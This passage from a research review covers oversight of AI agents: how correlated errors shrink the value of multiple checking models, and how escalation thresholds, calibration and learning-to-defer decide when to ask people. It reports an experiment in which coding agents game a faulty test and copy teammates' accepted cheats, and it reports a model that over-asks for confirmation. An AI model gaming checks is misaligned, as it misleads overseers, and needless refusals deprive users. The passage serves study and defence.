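A system designer might respond by adding more checking models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit. If k votes have an average correlation r, the variance of their mean is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times the variance of a single vote. For n independent votes it is 1/n times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the number of effective votes:

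n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors, measured against the majority answer of 100 human annotators, had a mean correlation of 0.391. So the nine models count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. A panel of any size with this correlation would count as fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

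The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A simulation in which the models erred independently, each with its own error rate, predicted about 94% accuracy for the vote. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern when three models diagnosed what students had misunderstood in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. On kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus, so anyone who looked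 only at the agreement among the models would have overrated them.

Effective votes are calculated from correlations between pairs of models, which aren't enough to determine how often every model on a panel fails at once. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions. A and B fail on question 1, A and C on question 2, B and C on question 3, and nobody on question 4. Now suppose all three fail on question 1 and each fails alone on one of the others. In both scenarios, every model gets half the questions wrong and every pair fails together once, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But all three models fail together on a quarter of the questions in the second scenario and on none in the first.

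*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this limit in general and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models tested, which came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times the rate Chen predicted from pairwise correlations, though with only 17 such problems the ratio could plausibly lie between 1.7 and 3.4. On problems like these, passing the case to any other model in the group would be useless.

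The answer format also affects how often models fail together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, and for each question, at least one model answered correctly. Without the options, all the models failed on the same 10 questions. Multiple-choice tests let some model guess correctly, so they may make a group of models look safer than it would be when writing free-form tool calls.

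### When wrong answers match

Models that get the same item wrong don't always give the same wrong answer. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's models got wrong, the models gave the same answer on 29 and differed on 22. A disagreement signal would have missed the 29 but flagged the 22, even though no model answered them correctly.

When two language models both answer a question incorrectly, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

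Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found an even higher rate in a field with less training material. They gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting often picked an attractive wrong answer. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

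These shared errors also distort a model's judgments of other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overrated models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The effect was largest for models from the grader's developer.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that language models acting as judges prefer models similar to themselves, even when those models come from other developers. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, judging free-text answers, rated a small Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. The preference for similar models remained when the researchers controlled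 for accuracy, but they could not show that similarity caused it.

Both groups report that the problem grows with capability. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their wrong answers, even after controlling for developer and, where known, architecture. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The better the models, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The overlap was only slightly greater on harder questions, so the trend doesn't seem to arise because better models' remaining mistakes are on harder questions.

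The total number of unnoticed errors can fall even as the correlation between models' errors rises. In an invented example, both models in a weaker pair accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.2. In a stronger pair, both accept 5% and the correlation is 0.5. The share of false claims that both models accept falls from 7.2% to 2.6%, so the stronger pair is safer. But the share of one model's errors that the other exposes also falls, from 64% to about 48%. As models improve, a second model may add less protection even while the system makes fewer mistakes overall.

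### Mistakes that spread between agents

Models can share errors because of their training, but agents that work together can also copy mistakes from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) showed this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told the agent to stop and report a task it could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

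When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same in both conditions.

The label explains part of the effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Most agents still copied the cheat, perhaps because the record showed them working code that passed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer judged the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. 172 agents then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated as well.

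Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents.

Warnings in the team chat reduced cheating if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Models also differed, with Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

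Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the rates may not carry over to other work. Still, error correlation depends on what the models read as well as how they were built. Two models' errors can be nearly independent when the models are run separately, then become highly correlated once both read the same record.

The AI reviewer's record gives some reason for optimism, because it ran on the same model as the agents and still rejected 171 of the 172 cheats. A model can evidently recognise a violation it would commit itself, which fits Pochampally's finding that models ask permission more readily when they judge an action than when they carry out the task. But the reviewer could see the cheat in the code, whereas two models that both believe "orders-copy" is a spare copy have no such evidence of their mistake.

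### Why disagreement is still useful

Shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement much more than the evidence from disagreement. If two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, however similar their training. Consider 10,000 yes-or-no questions on which the acting model errs 10% of the time and the checking model 5%:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 |
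|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models disagree | 1,400 | 1,008 |
| Acting model wrong when they disagree | 68% | 75% |
| Acting model wrong when they agree | 0.6% | 2.7% |

When the two models' errors are correlated, a disagreement is slightly more likely to mean that the acting model is wrong, because the checking model makes fewer errors on questions that the acting model gets right. But the error rate among answers they agree on is more than four times as high as it would be without the correlation.

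Kohli's results show the same asymmetry. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far below the 99.98% expected if their errors were independent. When any model dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A system that sent every split to a person would therefore have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts, but that person would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items, most of which the majority had judged correctly.

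In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that agreement was a sign of correctness only under some conditions. The same confident errors appeared across providers more often than chance would explain. Reviewers should therefore also see some of the cases on which models agree. Gorbett and colleagues found that reviewers need not pick these cases at random. About 10% of the claims that two logistic probes both accepted were false, but the rate was 23% among the tenth of those claims on which the probes were least certain.

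### What accuracy, diversity and grounding can buy

In the example with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the checking model catches 75% of the acting model's errors. Replacing the checking model with one that accepts only 2% of false claims would raise the catch rate to 85%. Keeping the original checking model's accuracy but lowering the correlation to 0.2, roughly the improvement that Gorbett and colleagues saw from mixing model families, would raise the catch rate to 82%. Doing both would raise it to 90%.

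The value of diversity depends on how accurate the models are. The models in the 15-model test accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims, so many of their errors would have coincided by chance. If two models each accept only 1% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.3, both will accept the same false claim 0.31% of the time, and chance accounts for only 0.01 percentage points of that. Reducing correlation could therefore help very accurate models much more than it helped those in the test, because correlation causes almost all of their remaining false agreement.

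It is less clear how to get diversity. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation among the nine judges would raise them from 2.2 to 3.5 effective votes, but each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60. A different model may also be less accurate. When Chen let every trio from a pool of 15 models vote on hard questions, the trios scored on average ten percentage points below their best member. Among models of similar accuracy, however, a mixed trio beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average. That suggests looking for accurate candidates first and then choosing the one whose errors overlap least with the acting model's.

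Grounding means giving a model evidence from outside its training, such as a statute or a log file. Nearly every model failed some of the Colombian law questions, and several of those questions depended on a document the models did not have or a court ruling issued after their training. A sixteenth model with the same gaps would not provide the missing information. Manrique and colleagues therefore recommend grounding, but they did not test it. They cite earlier work in which commercial legal research tools that look up sources still answered wrongly 17% to 33% of the time.

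In a grounded check, the checking model also has to gather its evidence independently. In the disk example, two models could easily misread the name "orders-copy" in the same way, and either could discover the mistake by reading the production database's connection log. But if the checking model relied on the acting model's summary, it would learn only that no application had connected in 90 days, because the acting model had read the wrong server's log.

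## When a system should stop and ask

Suppose the checks give a proposed action a 70% chance of being right. That may be high enough for renaming a file but far too low for deleting a database. The cut-off for acting without asking should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how much time and attention asking would take.

### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Let p be the probability that the action is right. If the system acts, the average cost is (1 − p) × error cost. If it escalates to a reviewer who always decides correctly, it pays only the review cost. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

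p < 1 − (review cost / error cost)

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the system should ask when the probability p that its action is correct is below 75%. At p = 70%, acting without review costs $6 on average, which is more than the review. At p = 80%, it costs $4, so the system should go ahead. The threshold is the same if the review and the error are measured in minutes instead, because it depends only on their ratio.

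*Act or Escalate?*, by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, proves that only this threshold minimises the average cost when a model's estimates are perfectly calibrated. It also proves that a constant bias in those estimates raises the cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. In the example, a model that is overconfident by 10 percentage points would act on cases with a true probability as low as 65%, where acting costs 7 and asking costs 5.

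Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is wrong 15% of the time, an escalated case costs 5 + 0.15 × 20 = 8. Acting costs less than that whenever p is above 60%. If q is the probability that the reviewer is right, the rule becomes

p < q − (review cost / error cost)

which here gives 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same formula for a small model that can hand its work to a larger one, with the larger model in the reviewer's place.

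So cases between 60% and 75% are worth sending to a perfect reviewer but not to this one. If the reviewer were right only half the time, the threshold would drop to 25%. A company can't set the threshold sensibly without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch and how much a review costs once a backlog has formed.

### Comparing the machine with the reviewer case by case

The version with a fixed penalty for asking is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it, and relates the error rate to the rejection rate. Work in this tradition assigns the same penalty to every rejected case, whoever handles it afterwards.

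Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the person who receives a case handles some cases better than others. They imagined a model that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A fixed rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. For an illness the doctor knows well, the model should pass on more cases, including some it is fairly confident about. They called this approach learning to defer and showed that it reduces to the older rule if the person performs equally well on every case.

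With the costs used above, the system should escalate when the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the machine's by more than 25 percentage points. Three invented cases show how this differs from a single threshold of 60%:

| Proposed action | Machine right | Reviewer right | Cost of acting | Cost of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a stalled job | 55% | 60% | 9 | 13 |
| Delete an old archive | 55% | 95% | 9 | 6 |
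| Close a customer's account | 70% | 98% | 6 | 5.4 |

With the single threshold, the system would escalate the stalled job, where the reviewer hardly helps, and would close the account without asking, even though a review there is worthwhile.

A system has to learn from data which cases the reviewer handles well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add "defer" to the list of answers a classifier can give. Each training case includes the right answer and the expert's answer. Training raises the classifier's score for the right answer, and if the expert was right, it also raises the score for "defer". They prove that the ideal solution under this training defers exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. The method can also include a penalty for deferring.

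Training the two parts together can also change what the classifier learns. In one of their examples, the data come from two groups, and the classifier can only draw a straight line between two classes. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. If the classifier is trained alone, it fits a compromise line that separates the classes poorly in both groups. If its training accounts for the expert, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

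For agents, data on reviewers' judgments is difficult to collect. Madras and colleagues simulated their decision-makers because records of real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. A company whose reviewers see only escalated actions has no record of how they would have judged the rest, so it would have to send them some of the other actions too.

### How language models decide when to escalate

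Many agents have no trained deferral rule, so the language model decides whether to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make this decision. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. The researchers knew the real outcome in every case.

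Each test had two turns. In the first, the model made a prediction and explained it in one sentence. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. In most conditions the prompt stated how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applications with a credit score above 700. This let the researchers vary the model's apparent chance of being right and measure how often it escalated.

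All eight models escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their escalation rates started at very different levels. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. The last column of the table uses the cost rule, assuming a perfect reviewer, to convert each threshold into the ratio of error cost to review cost for which that threshold would be the right choice.

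| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost ÷ review cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would still escalate more than half of its cases even if it were certain to be right. The prompts didn't say how serious errors or escalations were, so a low threshold isn't wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get an agent that behaves as if errors were about one-fifth as serious, and the company couldn't have predicted this from the models' size or design. The thresholds also leave out some irregularity, since several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as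 accuracy rose.

The researchers then removed the stated accuracy from the prompt. If a model now escalated as often as it had when the prompt put accuracy at 90%, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The inference is indirect, because removing the number could change a model's behaviour for other reasons. Still, the errors were often large, and Qwen3.5-9B overestimated itself by up to 41 points. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated itself by 38 points on one set of loan cases and overestimated itself by 27 points on one set of Wikipedia comments.

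Models' estimates of their own accuracy were also largely unrelated to how likely they were to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate, 97%, and was among the most likely to escalate. An engineer therefore has to measure both.

Better prompts helped some models. The researchers told two of them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason for longer. Under that ratio, a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident in its answer. The table shows how often each model's choice matched this rule.

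| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither more reasoning nor stated costs helped Qwen much on its own. With only more reasoning, its predictions improved, but it escalated less and acted too often.

Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples in which the model reads the accuracy from the prompt, multiplies the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalates if the result exceeds 1. They tested it on four kinds of task, including the film choices, which were not in its training data, and with three ways of describing the costs. It chose correctly every time in eleven of the twelve combinations and 98.3% of the time in the other.

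That score measures whether the model applied the formula to a number it had been given. Training had not taught the model to estimate that number itself. When the researchers left it out, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from there, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because some choices barely depend on the estimate. If an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any of the invented numbers leads to escalation. At a cost ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the estimate can change the decision, only 48% to 68% of choices were correct.

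### Setting a cut-off from labelled cases

One way around unreliable confidence is to check it against cases whose answers are known. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this for models that judge which of two AI-written texts people would prefer. They choose the cut-off as follows:

1. Collect a calibration set of about 500 comparisons that people have already judged.
2. Run the judging model on each one and record its choice and its confidence.
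3. Choose how much disagreement with people to tolerate, such as 10%.
4. Start with a very strict cut-off, such as a confidence of 0.999, and count the disagreements among the cases above it.
5. From that count, calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, which allows for bad luck in the sample.
6. Lower the cut-off step by step and keep the last one before the bound exceeds the tolerated rate.

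Whether a cut-off passes depends on the upper bound of the disagreement rate, not the observed rate. Suppose 200 cases lie above a cut-off and the model disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper bound at 90% certainty is just under 9%, so the cut-off passes. A looser cut-off might admit 300 cases with 27 disagreements, or 9%. That rate looks acceptable, but its upper bound is above 11%, so the cut-off fails.

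Jung and colleagues base the confidence score on a form of disagreement. They prompt the model five times, each time with example judgments from a different annotator, and average the probabilities it gives to each answer. This cut GPT-4's calibration error by about half compared with asking the model how sure it was. If a cheap model's confidence falls below its cut-off, the case goes to a stronger model with its own cut-off. If the strongest model also falls short, the system gives no verdict.

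In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the system judged 55.7% of the cases. Over 1,000 random choices of calibration set, it reached the target 90.8% of the time, in line with the theory. GPT-4 alone, with a cut-off chosen only because it met the target on the calibration set, judged slightly more cases (57.7%) but reached the target only 47.5% of the time. In a separate test on chatbot answers, the cases the system left undecided were also harder for people, who agreed with one another less often on them.

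A judge that favors whichever answer comes first can be confidently wrong. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses this bias by presenting each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the probabilities. If a model prefers answer A with probability 0.9 when A comes first but 0.3 when A comes second, the average is 0.6, and the system treats the case as highly uncertain.

SCOPE's calibration is also less strict than that of Jung and colleagues. With a 10% target, the number of errors plus one must not exceed a tenth of the accepted cases, so 200 accepted cases may contain up to 19 errors. The bound of Jung and colleagues would allow only 14. SCOPE can therefore accept more cases, but its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate below 10% on average over possible calibration sets, while Jung and colleagues guarantee that at least nine in ten calibration sets will give a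 cut-off that meets the target.

Neither guarantee covers how many cases are left for people to decide. With a target error rate of 10%, SCOPE's error rates were between 9.7% and 9.9% on three collections of human preferences, but the share of cases it accepted ranged from 25% to 98%, depending on the model and the collection. When the target was lowered to 5% on one collection, SCOPE accepted 1.8% of cases with a 7-billion-parameter model and 7.2% with a 70-billion-parameter model.

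A 5% error rate would still be far too high for deleting databases. To certify a rate of 0.1% with the bound of Jung and colleagues, an engineer would need about 2,300 accepted calibration cases without an error, compared with 22 for a rate of 10%. The rate is also an average over all accepted actions, so if deletions make up 1% of them, the system could get every deletion wrong and still meet a 10% target.

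Both methods also require that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. The calculation uses the error rate above the cut-off in the calibration set to predict the error rate above it on new cases. If an engineer calibrates an agent on cleaning up test servers and then gives it access to production servers, a confidence of 0.95 may no longer correspond to the same error rate.

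Jung and colleagues tried a moderate change of this kind by calibrating on texts from some AI models and testing on texts from others. The system still reached its target more than 90% of the time. But the questions and the people judging them came from the same source, so the test provides little evidence about an agent that receives a new tool. Badshah and colleagues warn that changed prompts or strategic behaviour by a model could also weaken the guarantee.

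### Handing over partway through a task

An agent can also detect during its work that it is failing. Shaikh calls this self-escalation. While a small model writes an answer, software uses the model's uncertainty about each token to keep updating the estimated chance that the finished answer will be right. If the estimate drops too low, the software hands the task to a larger model. Token uncertainty is an imperfect sign of error, so the software has to learn from earlier graded answers how it relates to the chance of being right.

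A system should sometimes wait before asking, because the next few tokens may show whether it needs help. In a simulation, a rule that compared only handing over now with finishing alone escalated 68% of the tasks and got 93.4% right. A rule that also accounted for the evidence still to come escalated 40% and got 96.0% right. For an agent with tools, waiting carries little risk only as long as the next step can be undone.

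Shaikh also ran a small real test on 257 programming tasks, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the software handed over 37% of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. The pair wrote slightly fewer tokens than the small model alone, because the software cut off failing attempts early. The token count overstates the saving, since each token from the larger model takes more compute to produce. A handover could not have rescued 43 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, because the larger model failed them too.

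This method doesn't catch confident errors. In the simulation, Shaikh made a growing share of the failing answers look like successful ones. When that share reached 30%, accuracy had fallen from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate from 47% to 37%, so the system escalated less often while making more errors. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the signal doesn't distinguish those failures from successes.

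### Confident and irreversible

The agent in the disk example was in this situation. It had read a log that seemed to prove the database idle, so it may well have been 97% sure. Suppose its confidence was well calibrated, a wrong deletion costs 2,000, and a review still costs 5. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for acting without review is 99.75%, so at 97% the agent should ask.

With a reviewer who is right 85% of the time, the formula gives 84.75%, and the agent should delete the database. In fact, no error cost, however large, could push the threshold above 85%. The reason is that the formula charges 2,000 for every mistake the reviewer makes, including the mistake of refusing a harmless deletion. That refusal might cost only 20, because the engineer can simply ask again. If the reviewer errs 15% of the time in each direction, the average costs are:

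- acting: 0.03 × 2,000 = 60
- escalating: 5 + 0.03 × 0.15 × 2,000 + 0.97 × 0.15 × 20 ≈ 17

Assigning separate losses to wrong refusals and wrong approvals raises the threshold to about 99.5%. A fallible reviewer is well worth asking when a wrong refusal does little harm and a wrong approval does a lot. Making the action reversible can be better still. If making a backup adds a loss of 10 and reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to 20, backing up and then deleting gives an average loss of 10.6 without a reviewer.

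The cost rule covers high stakes in principle, but applying it would require a model to distinguish a 99% chance from a 99.7% chance, and the models in *Act or Escalate?* were sometimes wrong by tens of percentage points. A trigger based on stakes avoids this problem because the software stops every action of a certain kind, such as deleting a database, regardless of the model's confidence.

A common but crude rule is to ask before any action in a broad category. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, Anthropic's coding agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, unless the user turns on automatic approval. Such a rule stops many harmless actions.

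Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose narrower conditions, which they call informed abstention. Before each tool call, software outside the model looks for three kinds of gap:

- **Specification:** the call lacks required information. If a user writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- **Verification:** the action depends on something nobody has confirmed. The agent should run one limited check and hand over to a person if that fails.
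- **Authority:** the action makes a commitment or a major change that the user has not specifically approved. The agent should describe the action and ask.

The company, not the model, decides in its policy which tools count as high-impact. In the disk example, the engineer had never approved deleting a database, so the software would have stopped the call even if both models had been certain.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this with seven models on 144 simulated tasks in personnel management and server administration. In 120 tasks, the agent should have stopped because something was missing. In the other 24, the user had supplied everything, including approval. The table compares agents with no policy, agents with the policy in their instructions, and agents whose tool calls went through the software check.

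| Model | Hazards blocked: no policy | Instructed | Checked | Safe tasks done: no policy | Instructed | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 83% | 90% | 79% | 4% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 63% | 88% | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 76% | 90% | 29% | 8% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 82% | 91% | 46% | 63% | 92% |

With written instructions, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe tasks because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same instructions improved both safety and task completion for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an engineer can't predict how instructions will affect a model without testing it. The software check blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazards with every model, though Llama completed fewer safe tasks with the check than without it.

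These results probably overstate how well the check works, because the researchers wrote the hazards around the same three gaps that the software looks for. The score on safe tasks is also imprecise, since there were only 24 and each one changes it by about four points. Part of the check relies on another model, GPT-4o, to read each conversation and decide whether the user had approved the action, and it can misread an approval. Someone must also write the policy for every tool, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider manageable for a small set of tools but a serious burden for hundreds.

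Triggers based on stakes and triggers based on uncertainty miss different errors. A list of dangerous tools won't catch a wrong figure in a routine report, though a model that is unsure of the figure might flag it. An uncertainty trigger won't catch a deletion the model is wrongly confident about. A system can use both by always stopping to ask before the few actions that could do great damage and applying the cost rule to the rest.

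### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most extensive data on agents that stop by themselves. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Few of these stops were requests for permission. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude sorted the reasons into groups:

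| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The most common reason users interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some of those interruptions may mark points where the agent should have asked.

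A well-calibrated agent would ask more often on harder tasks, but so would an agent that chose its moments at random and asked more during complicated work. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may influence how often it stops. To find out whether Claude stops at the right moments, researchers would have to know which turns without a question contained a mistake.

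The agent's own judgment matters more as users gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But an interruption usually comes after the agent has begun to act, which is too late to stop a deletion that takes seconds.

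Anthropic also examined 998,481 individual tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible, and a typical example was an email to a customer. If that is roughly right, a rule that sent every irreversible action to a person would stop about 8 calls in 1,000, far fewer than a rule that stops every shell command. But the estimate is a weak basis for such a rule because Claude judged each call separately and could not see how calls combined. Deleting a file and deleting its backup may each look harmless if the other copy is assumed to exist, but together they destroy the data.

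## Asking for help when plausible models disagree

The cost rule needs a good estimate of the chance that an action is right, and a model that is confidently wrong about a database gives a bad one. Some theorists have designed systems that don't need this estimate. Such a system keeps many hypotheses about what a trusted person would do. It acts alone only as far as all the plausible hypotheses allow, and otherwise asks that person.

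*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives the most general result of this kind. In imitation learning, a program learns to act as a human demonstrator would. Earlier guarantees covered only environments that restart, such as one where a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues assume that nothing ever restarts, so the learner has to avoid serious mistakes while it is still learning.

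### How the learner decides

A hypothesis here is a complete rule that gives the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, given everything that has happened so far. The learner works as follows:

1. Give every hypothesis a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that action. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
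3. Rank the hypotheses by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more hypotheses.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it.
5. If the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, written θ, ask the demonstrator to choose.

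Suppose the learner has kept three hypotheses and can take action A or action B:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The learner takes A with probability 0.2, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.5.

Suppose hypothesis 2 is correct, the three hypotheses began with equal weights, and α is 0.05. After ten questions, the demonstrator has chosen A six times and B four times. The weights are then about 44%, 55% and 1%, so the learner drops hypothesis 3. The lowest probabilities become 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, and the chance of asking falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

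As long as the learner keeps the correct hypothesis, it takes an action by itself with probability at most p, where p is the probability that the demonstrator would take that action. Asking for help adds θp, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p. This is zero for any action the demonstrator would never take.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a simulated travel agency whose three clients want restaurant recommendations. The demonstrator picks four features for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client quits if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million hypotheses. Clients made requests in roughly 12,300 of the 32,768 time steps. The learner asked the demonstrator for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

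### What the theorems promise

Let w be the starting weight of the correct hypothesis and |A| the number of possible actions. The first guarantee is that the learner keeps the correct hypothesis forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a hundredth of w, that probability is at least 99%.

The second guarantee limits how often the learner asks. If θₜ is the chance of asking at step t, then

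E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

and E stands for the expected value. The sum runs over all time, so the chance of asking must shrink, although the learner may never stop asking completely. The inequality implies that the average rate of asking over t steps falls at least as fast as t to the power −1/3. Running the learner a thousand times longer lowers the ceiling on that rate tenfold.

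The third guarantee concerns harm. Take any event that could happen within t steps, and let P_d be its probability if the demonstrator chose every action. The probability that the event happens under the learner, while the learner still has the correct hypothesis, is at most

t²s / [log(t²s / (27P_d)) − 3 log log(1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3P_d^(1/3)))]³

An event that would have been sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the learner. This bound holds for every event, so nobody has to define which ones are bad. It leaves out the possibility that the learner drops the correct hypothesis, which adds at most α/w to an event's probability.

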